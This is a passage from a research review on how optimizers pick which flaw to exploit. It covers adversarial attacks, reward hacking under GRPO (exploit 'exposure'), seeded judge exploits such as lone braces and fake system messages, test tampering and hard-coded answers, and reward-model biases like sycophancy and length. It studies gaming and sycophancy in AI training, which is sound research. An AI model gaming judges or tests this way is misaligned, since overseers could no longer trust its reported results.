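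Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task with a correct answer for every possible input. The input numbers form k groups, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. A network has to compress them into m dimensions, with m smaller than k. If v_a and v_b are the directions for the original and target classes, the most efficient attack changes input i in proportion to

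$$v_i\cdot(v_b-v_a),$$

where v_i is that input's direction in the compressed space. Actual attacks matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. The match is weak evidence for superposition by itself, because the main toy network is linear and the formula would describe its best attack even if nothing overlapped. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes that the formula doesn't establish the cause.

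The interventions are more informative. When the network had one dimension per class, its class directions became perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. When the team forced only one class's direction to be perpendicular to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

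Superposition could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. With seven classes in two dimensions, networks trained from different starting weights arranged the classes differently when the inputs were independent, and only 18% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 94% transferred. This could connect the two sides of the bugs-or-features dispute, because the data help determine the overlaps within the network.

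Stevinson and colleagues then trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and inserted a bottleneck before its output, leaving the earlier weights fixed. As they narrowed the bottleneck from ten dimensions to two, accuracy on normal pictures fell from 81% to 54%. Robustness fell even after they adjusted for the lower accuracy, and attacks transferred more often. But they created this superposition deliberately, and only among the ten class directions, so the experiment does not show how much superposition contributes to attacks on unmodified networks.

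Attacks can also work without superposition. In another experiment, a network learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by a fixed number. It represented the numbers as sine and cosine waves in perpendicular directions, but small changes to the input could make it give wrong answers. The attacks disrupted the frequencies the network used, and none transferred to networks that used different ones.

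### Simple to compute, but learned late

In the superposition work, "simple" means linear, since each feature is a direction and an attack adds up overlaps between directions. The toy features are all about equally complex, and the experiments show that overlap can determine which of them an attack changes. Because the features differ so little in complexity, the experiments can't show whether attackers prefer simpler ones.

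Linearity therefore predicts fairly well which features attacks exploit, but short description length doesn't. A perturbation that pushes many unrelated features at once looks like noise and can take a long list of numbers to write down, although the formula that generates it from the network's weights is short. The experiments on universal and low-frequency perturbations gave mixed evidence on whether attacks exploit shared directions and low frequencies.

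Ranking features by kernel eigenvalue gives nearly the opposite of the order the conjecture predicts. In Goh's linear case, if two features are equally useful, the one that varies less is learned later but takes a smaller perturbation to flip. An attacker whose perturbation limit grows from zero would therefore flip the later-learned feature first. Tsilivis and Kempe's results suggest that very wide networks behave similarly, but the evidence for ordinary deep networks is still indirect.

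## Which flaw in a reward does a policy exploit first?

In the most direct tests so far, the first flaw a policy exploits is the one that earns reward most often at the start of training. This depends on how often the policy produces the exploit and how often the judge accepts it, and the product of these two rates predicts the first exploit better than either rate alone. Simplicity matters here mainly in the sense of code length under the starting policy, which gives an advantage to exploits that the policy already tends to write.

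### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues call this product exposure. An exploit's propensity p is the share of the starting policy's answers that consist of it. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it as correct. With N answers per training step, the exposure is

$$N\times p\times \mathrm{FPR},$$

the average number of rewarded exploits per step at the start. In their runs N was 256. An exploit that makes up 1% of answers and passes half the time has an exposure of 1.28, while one that makes up 0.2% and always passes has an exposure of 0.51. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second as the worse flaw, but exposure predicts that the policy will exploit the first one sooner.

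To test this, they used a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, maths problems with whole-number answers, and their 14 families of worthless answers. The families included lone symbols, random characters, reasoning openers, planted verdicts and bare claims of correctness. They chose one string for each family (fresh random characters for the gibberish family) and tested it on seven judges with 471 problems. One judge, xVerify, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems. Another, which its developers had fine-tuned for grading, accepted "{" on 63%. The largest judge, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model from 2026, accepted "{" on 85% and almost nothing else.

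The policy hardly ever wrote such answers unprompted, so the team raised the propensities by fine-tuning. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers and replaced some with exploits, so that each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three starting policies and rotated the doses, so every family received each dose once. Because the doses did not depend on the FPRs, the team could separate the effect of propensity from the effect of FPR. The two might otherwise be correlated, for example when a judge accepts a format that the policy happens to favour.

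### Thirty-six training runs

The team recorded every exposure before training, then trained with GRPO for 300 steps, with the judge as the only source of reward. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of judge-accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive evaluations.

A policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest FPR in six and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity.

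In 24 of the runs, the team also measured how well each score separated exploited from unexploited patterns, using the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. This probability was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for FPR and 0.847 for propensity. FPR does well partly because many patterns have an FPR near zero, and a pattern that never passes can't be exploited. Exposure has a clearer advantage in predicting which of several patterns that pass fairly often will be exploited first.

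The judge's overall accuracy predicted exploitation poorly, scoring 0.379, which is worse than guessing. Huang and colleagues had found that policies exploited a fine-tuned grader in training but not the less accurate model it came from. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both. The policies exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three hard-problem runs and the original model in one. The fine-tuned grader was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone brace as an answer almost five times as often.

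*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical analysis, proves that GRPO improves accuracy whenever the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, so errors only slow learning down. Both of these judges easily met that condition on ordinary answers. But the analysis describes the judge with a single false-positive rate, and that average can mislead because a policy can move towards the particular wrong answers that pass most often.

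Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs. Across the 12 first exploits, the starting step was roughly 281 divided by exposure, so an exposure of 2 implies a start around step 138 and an exposure of 4 around step 67. We would expect this if a policy needs a roughly fixed number of rewarded examples before an exploit spreads, but the number varied from 234 to 804.

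These results call for some caution because all the runs used one small policy, and the 12 with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of it. Exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would include by accident. Three control runs with no seeded exploits had no exploitation, so the experiment shows which available flaw a policy exploits first, but not how a policy comes to produce exploits.

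*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describes independent evidence for a similar rule. Egashira and colleagues rewarded wrong answers that contained a chosen trigger. The damage tracked the trigger's starting frequency multiplied by its advantage, which is how much better than average answers with the trigger scored. Rewarding the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, while the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The survey also describes a case in which the policy found a flaw by itself, and five of ten runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

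### Two exploits at a time

Lyu and colleagues then ran a sharper test with far fewer seeded examples. They seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions. They trained two policies for each pair. The table gives the figures for the first policy trained for each pair, with the eventual winner listed first.

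| Pattern | Propensity | FPR | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| Claim of proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 |
| Claim of proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. That pattern had the lower FPR in the first two pairs and the lower propensity in the third. In every run, exploitation began within the time window predicted in advance, but always early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The team trained a policy only if one pattern had at least 1.3 times the exposure of the other, so these runs don't show how well exposure predicts which pattern is exploited first when the exposures are closer.

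Four further runs each repeated an earlier run with a rule that rejected one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of them, propensity in two and FPR in none. In the fourth, exposure wrongly predicted the fake system message. The judge accepted that message 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's starting answers, so writing the message was only slightly more likely to succeed than writing an average answer.

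Exposure applies only to the first exploit, and one that the judge accepts more often sometimes took over later.

### Exposure as code length

Lyu and colleagues do not present exposure as a measure of simplicity, but their formula can be read that way. An exploit's code length under the starting policy is L = −log₂ p, so the logarithm of its exposure per answer is

$$\log_2(p\times\mathrm{FPR})=\log_2\mathrm{FPR}-L.$$

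Each extra bit of code length halves the exposure, just as halving the FPR does. In the second pair above, the brace has a code length of 5.3 bits and "Thought process:" has 7.2. The brace's lower FPR offsets only 0.3 bits of that 1.9-bit difference, so the brace has the higher exposure. In the third pair, the claim of proof is 0.4 bits longer than the fake system message, but its higher FPR is equivalent to a code 1.6 bits shorter, so the claim of proof has the higher exposure.

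The third pair therefore contradicts the strongest version of the claim, that the first exploit is always the one with the shortest code. So does the fact that propensity alone predicted only two of the 12 winners. Propensity may have mattered less here than it usually would, because the seeded doses differed by less than four bits while the FPRs differed by more than seven. The runs also don't show that a bit of propensity matters as much as a bit of FPR, because giving propensity anywhere from 0.46 to 1.66 times the weight of FPR would have predicted the same 12 winners.

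The length of the text was a poor guide to which claim won. The claim of authority ("After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct") is longer than the claim of proof, but it won both contests between the two. Code length and short description differ here because the fine-tuning made a long sentence easy for the policy to produce.

A variation on the main analysis also fits this reading, since code length is based on a string's total probability rather than its average probability per token. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the sampled propensities with the total probability the policy assigned to each string, exposure separated exploited from unexploited patterns as well as before, at 0.976. When they used the average per token instead, the figure fell to 0.543.

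Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a test without seeding. The company asked a one-billion-parameter language model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run. The words differed in how often they appeared before training.

| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Code length | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|---|
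| Whisper | 83.59% | 0.3 bits | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 3.7 bits | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 6.0 bits | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 7.7 bits | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 8.3 bits | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 9.3 bits | more than 100 |

Each exploit is a single word that always earns the reward, so neither description length nor FPR can explain the differences. The order matches code length exactly, although each word had its own run, so the words did not compete. The rarest words took even longer than steady exponential growth would imply. "Forgotten" and "midnight" took about four steps for each doubling, "ocean" and "copper" about six, and "Tuesday" more than 12. A word with a frequency of 0.16% appears in only about one in five batches of 128 stories, so much of the early delay probably comes from waiting for the first examples.

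If code length matters, different models should favour different exploits of the same reward. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found such differences in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, where they trained four models in a coding environment with the same three known exploits. Two models mostly ended the test program early with a success signal, while another mostly added a configuration file that changed failures to passes.

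### One string or a whole kind of exploit

Code length is harder to measure when many different texts amount to the same exploit. The research group EleutherAI studied this with GPT-OSS-20b, a 20-billion-parameter language model, and coding problems whose graders had known flaws. They trained the model to imitate some kinds of exploit and measured when other kinds appeared. The probability of specific example exploits did not help predict which kinds would emerge, scoring 0.45 to 0.50 on the same scale as Lyu and colleagues' figures.

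This is consistent with the finding about total string probability. Lyu and colleagues seeded one exact string for most families, so that string accounted for most of the family's probability. In a coding problem, many programs can exploit the same flaw, and one example chosen by a researcher may have a tiny share of their total probability. The relevant code length is therefore that of all these programs together, which usually has to be estimated by sampling.

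EleutherAI's results also offer some support for a link with complexity in the ordinary sense, since the kinds of exploit that appeared late were generally more complicated than those that appeared early, though the researchers say the pattern is not clear-cut. Most early exploits seemed accidental. Of the 56 found at one early checkpoint, 62.5% followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". However, the model was imitating examples rather than learning from a reward, so the order reflects which exploits became easy to produce, without any selection by a judge.

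### Biases that accompany good answers

Some exploits are features of an otherwise genuine answer, and a policy may learn them along with the task. To study this, Wang, Hao and colleagues built an environment called CHERRL (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). One judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. A second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a polite tone, praise of the answer itself, or a three-part format. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on an instruction-following dataset (VerInstruct) and a medical one (HealthBench), rewarding one feature in each run.

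Six of the eight combinations led to reward hacking, which began between steps 68 and 478. Wang and colleagues counted hacking as started once the reward had clearly diverged from the first judge's score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. They then compared each starting step with how strongly the feature had been associated with success in the first 60 steps, before any hacking.

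Their measure is the odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio of 1 means no association. A ratio of 0.57 would result, for example, if 40% of answers without the feature succeeded but only about 28% of those with it did.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Produced on request |
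|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 100% |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 66% |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 95% |
| HealthBench | Polite tone | 1.02 | 68 | 98.7% |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 100% |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 95% |

Within each dataset, hacking began earlier for features with a higher odds ratio. With two datasets of three features each, both orders would match by chance one time in 36. The relationship is weaker across datasets, since hacking began at step 301 for a feature with a ratio of 0.86 in one and at step 91 for a feature with a ratio of 0.91 in the other.

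Wang and colleagues suggest that learning the task also reinforces features that accompany good answers and discourages those that accompany bad ones. This could change how often the policy produces a feature before the feature's own bonus has much effect. But the bonus was large compared with the differences in success that these ratios imply, so the association with success may not be the only cause. The features' starting frequencies may also matter, and the comparison does not separate the two. The researchers suggest rarity as the reason two combinations never led to hacking.

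The last column of the table shows why propensity has to mean what a policy does unprompted. The model produced self-praise 95% of the time when asked, yet self-praise was the last feature to take hold on both datasets, so being able to produce an exploit evidently doesn't make it likely to come first.

A policy's ability to produce a feature may affect how fast the exploit spreads once it has begun. The three-part format was the hardest feature to produce on request and the slowest to spread. Its share of high-scoring answers took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference. In the medical run that rewarded particular words, the share rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The team concludes that difficulty limits the speed of exploitation, but bases this on a single format run.

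### Why hard problems matter

In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times in eight, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse.

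GRPO's way of comparing answers helps explain this. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, the mean reward is q. The sample variance, which divides by seven instead of eight, is 8q(1 − q)/7. An accepted answer therefore has the advantage

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. The advantage is 1.87 at q = 0.2 and 0.70 at q = 0.64, so each accepted exploit pushes the policy about 2.7 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

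Rejected exploits also count, because they have a negative advantage. For an exploit with a given FPR, the average over accepted and rejected copies is

$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}}.$$

An exploit that passes 60% of the time has an average advantage of 0.94 on the hard problems and −0.08 on the easy ones, where an ordinary answer passes more often. Training on the easy problems would make this exploit rarer. It would still make an exploit that passes 90% of the time more common, but that exploit's average advantage is only 0.51 on the easy problems, compared with 1.64 on the hard ones.

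When Lyu and colleagues multiplied propensity by this average advantage, they separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than with exposure (0.993 against 0.974). They treat this result as secondary because it was not one of their five main tests. The easy and hard problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

Hacking can take hold quickly even when the task is easy. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the model also had a visible task of writing prose that met a list of rules, and the hidden word added to its score for that task. Hacking took hold after 38 steps when the visible task was nearly impossible and after 47 when it was trivially easy, but only after 77 when the model could steadily improve at it.

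The different reward rules can explain this. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, an exploit replaced the answer and could earn no more than a correct answer, so it offered little gain on easy problems. In Prime Intellect's runs, a perfect answer with the hidden word scored higher than one without it. Once every answer met the visible rules, only the hidden word still affected the score.

### When the starting rate is not enough

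Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that the initial hacking rate alone does not determine when hacking takes over. They counted hacking as having taken over at the first step where at least half the answers were hacks. Their 325 training runs used programming problems and models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the model could earn full reward by writing its own version of the program that tested its solution, and in the rest by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt.

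A policy that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach that point than one that hacked less. For the same starting policy, the time varied widely with the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate, and it varied even between runs with identical settings.

These results are compatible with exposure because the two studies make different comparisons. One uses exposure to rank rival exploits within a single run, where they share a learning rate, problems and group size. Deng and colleagues mostly compare whole runs, in which those settings differ. In the rule that exploitation starts at about step 281 divided by exposure, the number 281 comes from one training setup. A higher learning rate would presumably reduce it for every exploit without changing their order.

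Lyu and colleagues' data have the same limitation. An exposure of 9.4 on easy problems led to no exploit, while an exposure of about 2 could be enough for one on hard problems. Within a run, the first exploit was always the one with the highest exposure, but comparing raw exposures between these runs would have given the wrong answer.

Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator to predict onset from the full training setup. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It uses earlier runs to estimate how a reward for one kind of answer on one problem changes the probabilities on others. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then predicted eight setups for the larger model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for predictions based on five real runs of the same setup. One of the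 eight setups counted as a perfect prediction for both methods, probably because hacking never reached the threshold in the time allowed. Excluding that setup, the simulator's average error would be 12.9%.

The simulator also produced problem orders meant to delay hacking. In real training, these orders postponed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. Hacking tended to start earlier when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, where few correct answers compete with hacks. That fits the advantage formula, which gives an accepted hack a larger advantage when few other answers in its group are accepted. Generating more answers per problem could also make hacking start earlier, probably because a rare hack is then more likely to turn up.

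In the runs with visible examples, hard-coding eventually dominated, although clear cases of it had been much rarer than faulty programs that happened to pass only the examples. This result concerns the final outcome, so it doesn't refute exposure's prediction about the first exploit. But it suggests that whether an exploit works across problems also matters, which an average starting rate doesn't measure. A faulty program that happens to pass one problem's examples is of little use on the next, whereas a policy can hard-code the examples for any problem. The simulator's results are consistent with this explanation, since the sample answers for the three problems it ranked as most likely to spread hacking to others all used hard-coding or similar shortcuts.

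## Where does the pressure go when a simple flaw is removed?

Removing a simple flaw from a reward can make another flaw worse. In the clearest experiment so far, a penalty on long answers left a language model slightly more confident and much less accurate. The flaw that grows is not necessarily more complex than the one removed, and no study has yet tested whether it usually is.

### Surface features that reward models overvalue

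In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible, and compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people. The reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People also liked lists, so they disagreed with the reward models on only about 15% of those pairs, but they disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

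Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward models' training data also favored these features, but less strongly. For example, when only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found similar problems in five reward models, four of them recent. When correct answers included "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the share that outscored wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right.

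The results for length show that when developers try to remove a bias, an equally simple bias in the opposite direction can replace it. The oldest model scored a correct maths answer above a wrong one 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise, and 83.7% of the time when it was padded. The four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for wordiness, did worse when the correct answer was padded. In the most extreme case, the rate fell from 81.2% for concise answers to 56.2% for padded ones.

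### The compression account

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), offers a general explanation for such biases, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Whether an answer is what people want depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. A reward model compresses these into one number, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, can get the same score. The score still reflects surface traits that went with approval in the training comparisons, which the survey calls "survivor features". The policy then amplifies these traits because producing them is easier than reasoning better.

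Bharadwaj and colleagues' correlations fit the first half of this account, since the reward models relied on surface traits more than people did. But compression is not the only possible cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an ideal reward model with unlimited comparisons and no capacity limit. This model still rewards agreement with the user if the people who compared the answers favoured agreement on balance. The bias then comes from the comparisons, which the model has learned correctly.

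More compression can even help a reward model avoid some biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a reward model that can only weight the items of a written rubric, so it has less capacity to learn a bias that depends on information outside the rubric. But it still learned to reward sycophancy, which was in the rubric, although the constitution that guided the preference labels explicitly discouraged it. Which features a reward model can represent may therefore matter more than how many it discards.

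The features that survive also differ in complexity. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases involving length, hedging and answer position by removing one or a few directions from the reward model's internal representation. This did not work for agreement with the user, because removing that direction also made the reward models less likely to accept a user's correct suggestion, or had other harmful effects. Agreement is therefore not a simple feature in the linear sense, yet it survives in every reward model they tested.

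### Removing one feature from a reward

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study what happens after a developer removes one such feature. They start with a list of features φ, each a number such as an answer's length, and a reward R̃. The reward's linear reliance on the features is the set of weights in the best linear prediction of the reward:

$$g=\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\tilde R].$$

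The averages run over an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. The standard way to remove feature i is to subtract its part of the prediction:

$$\tilde R'=\tilde R-g_i\phi_i.$$

On the audit set, the new reward's reliance on feature i is exactly zero, and its reliance on the other features is unchanged. The correction therefore always passes a test for feature i on that set.

However, the trained policy writes different answers from those used to fit the correction, and the reward can depend on a feature differently in the new ones. Suppose a reward rises with length up to 300 words and then falls. A correction fitted to short answers would penalize length, which would worsen the reward's bias against very long answers.

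Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that estimates the average reward at each answer length and subtracts it. They used five reward models and best-of-n sampling with 64 answers per prompt. Across all prompts together, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. For one reward model, the correlation within prompts went from +0.088 to −0.228, so selection now favoured shorter answers.

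### A two-feature example

A correction can also shift a feature that it doesn't touch. Suppose a reward is aL + bC, where L is an answer's length and C is how confident it sounds. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting policy, follow bell curves, and have a correlation of ρ. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy has the same spread but different means:

$$\text{mean length}=\frac{a+\rho b}{\beta},\qquad \text{mean confidence}=\frac{b+\rho a}{\beta}.$$

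Let a = 1, b = 0.5, β = 1 and ρ = −0.6, so longer answers tend to hedge more. The optimal policy has a mean length of 0.7 and a mean confidence of −0.1. If the developer removes length from the reward, setting a to 0, mean length falls to −0.3 and mean confidence rises to 0.5. The policy used to sound slightly less confident than the starting policy and now sounds much more confident.

The reward for confidence is 0.5 throughout. Confidence rises because the reward for length had been favouring long, hedged answers, which kept confidence down. The change in mean confidence is

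$$-\frac{\rho a}{\beta},$$

so it would fall if longer answers tended to sound more confident, and would stay the same if the two were uncorrelated. "Pressure" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because there is no fixed amount of it that has to go somewhere.

The formula doesn't contain b, so removing length would raise mean confidence from −0.6 to 0 even if the reward ignored confidence. Lamparth and colleagues would still count this as redirection, because they define it by changes in the policy's average features. Redirection in their sense can therefore occur without the policy exploiting any reward for the feature that shifts.

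### Penalizing length in a real training run

Lamparth and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model, for 600 steps of GRPO against a reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens of an answer, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four seeds at each setting. To measure confidence, they asked the model factual questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right.

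| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. At λ = 8, a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 65% of the time, compared with 72% without the penalty. These changes were statistically significant at λ = 8 and borderline at λ = 4.

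Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias moves the policy towards another without improving the true reward. But confidence rose only slightly. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy. The penalty may instead have discouraged the policy from writing things that help it answer correctly. The team did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence for the trained policy's answers, a test that would help to separate the two explanations.

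At λ = 8, the penalty also did more than cancel a preference for length, making answers shorter than they were before any training. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as before training, and the harm was much less clear. The experiment used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and accuracy at λ = 8 has a wide confidence interval, from 29% to 52%.

Other models show some evidence of substitution. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues that applied the same kind of length penalty to three models, using a different reward model. Answer quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. The study described the refusals only qualitatively and did not compare their frequency with that in a run without the penalty.

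### Why an audit set can't certify a correction

The two-feature example also shows why tests on a fixed set of answers can miss substitution. Add a third feature, accuracy, and suppose it is the only thing the developer really wants. When the developer removes length from the reward, accuracy changes by minus its correlation with length, times a/β. With a = β = 1, four starting policies could give these results:

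| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

All four cases can have the same reward, correction and audit set, and differ only in the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that no score calculated from the audit set alone can distinguish the four outcomes, even if the score uses the true reward of every answer in the set.

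They also prove that a different test is sufficient. A developer optimizes one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then compares the two policies' true reward and their average values on every other spurious feature. The test requires a list of those features and can't detect substitution onto a feature missing from the list. The measure of true reward also has to be sensitive to the damage. In the length experiment, the penalty would have appeared harmless judged by MMLU accuracy alone.

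Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. Many of the corrections may have worked, but none of the works reported enough evidence to certify success. In five of them, a measure of true reward fell in at least one setting. The evidence for two of these five comes from the team's own tests, which include Fein and colleagues' method of removing directions. That method improved results for four of the five reward models. Another 12 works reported better results from the trained policy but did not measure enough other features, and the remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy. None measured the trained policy's confidence.

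### Patched shortcuts in image classifiers

*A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (Zhiheng Li and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a similar problem in image classifiers, using images with more than one shortcut. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, correcting for one labelled shortcut made networks rely more on an unlabelled one than ordinary training did. The same correction did help on images where neither shortcut was present.

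The mechanism is probably different from the one in the two-feature reward. A classifier that loses one shortcut has to fit the labels again, so it can put more weight on another. Suppose two cues each equal the label plus independent noise, and the label and each noise term have variance 1. The best linear prediction gives each cue a weight of 1/3. Without the first cue, the weight on the second rises to 1/2.

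These two cues are positively correlated, because both follow the label. In the reward example, removing a rewarded feature raises another only if the two are negatively correlated. The cases differ because subtracting a feature from a finished reward leaves the other weights unchanged, while retraining changes them. A developer who corrects a reward model by retraining it on new comparisons could therefore get both effects.

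### Is the replacement more complex?

When a simple flaw is removed, an optimizer can exploit a more complex one if nothing simpler is left. For example, when Shah and colleagues left out the linear feature, their networks learned the more complex slabs. But their data had only one simple feature to remove, whereas a reward model can have many simple flaws.

In the length experiment, hedging, the proposed replacement for length, was about as simple as length itself. Fein and colleagues put both in their low-complexity group because removing a single direction largely corrects each. They put agreement with the user in their high-complexity group, and Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in how often the policy gave in when a user challenged its answer. If removing a simple flaw tended to expose a more complex one, we might have expected the policy to give in more often, but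 one experiment is weak evidence.

The two-feature formula doesn't clearly predict whether agreement will rise or fall. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers to posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the post. This suggests that penalizing length could increase agreement. But they also cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit either wordiness or sycophancy alone increased both, which suggests that penalizing length could reduce agreement.

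The replacement need not be the next most rewarded flaw either. Suppose the reward in the earlier example also gives flattery a weight of 0.8, and flattery is uncorrelated with length and confidence. Removing length then leaves average flattery at 0.8 and raises average confidence from −0.1 to 0.5. Flattery is the larger bias before and after the correction, but only confidence grows. For whole-answer exploits, which a policy has to discover, the remaining exploit that earns reward most often may be a better guess for the replacement, as it was in most of Lyu and colleagues' runs with one pattern blocked.

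The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a progression towards more complicated exploits, from surface traits to fake reasoning, then manipulation of the judge, and finally tampering with tests or tools. It attributes this progression to more capable policies and stronger optimization, so it doesn't establish that patching a simple flaw leads the same policy to the next kind of exploit.

To separate these explanations, researchers could plant several flaws in a judge, as Lyu and colleagues planted exploits in a policy. They could then measure each flaw's complexity, starting frequency, reward, and correlation with the flaw they plan to remove. The best-rewarded remaining flaw would need to be simple in some runs and complex in others, with starting frequencies kept equal. They could then remove the leading flaw and train again from the same starting policy, alongside control runs that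 keep it. If simplicity matters in its own right, the simpler flaw should sometimes take over even when a more complex one earns more reward.

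## What changes when the optimizer gets stronger?

A stronger optimizer can drop a common exploit for a rarer one with higher reward, so it doesn't always exploit flaws in the same order as a weaker one. The formula for the optimal policy gives the exact level of optimization pressure at which the switch becomes worthwhile. Training often fails to make the switch because a policy has to produce an exploit before a reward can reinforce it. Agents that can read files and run code are less restricted by this, since they can inspect the program that scores them and work out exploits they would almost never find by chance.

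### What a reward advantage is worth in bits

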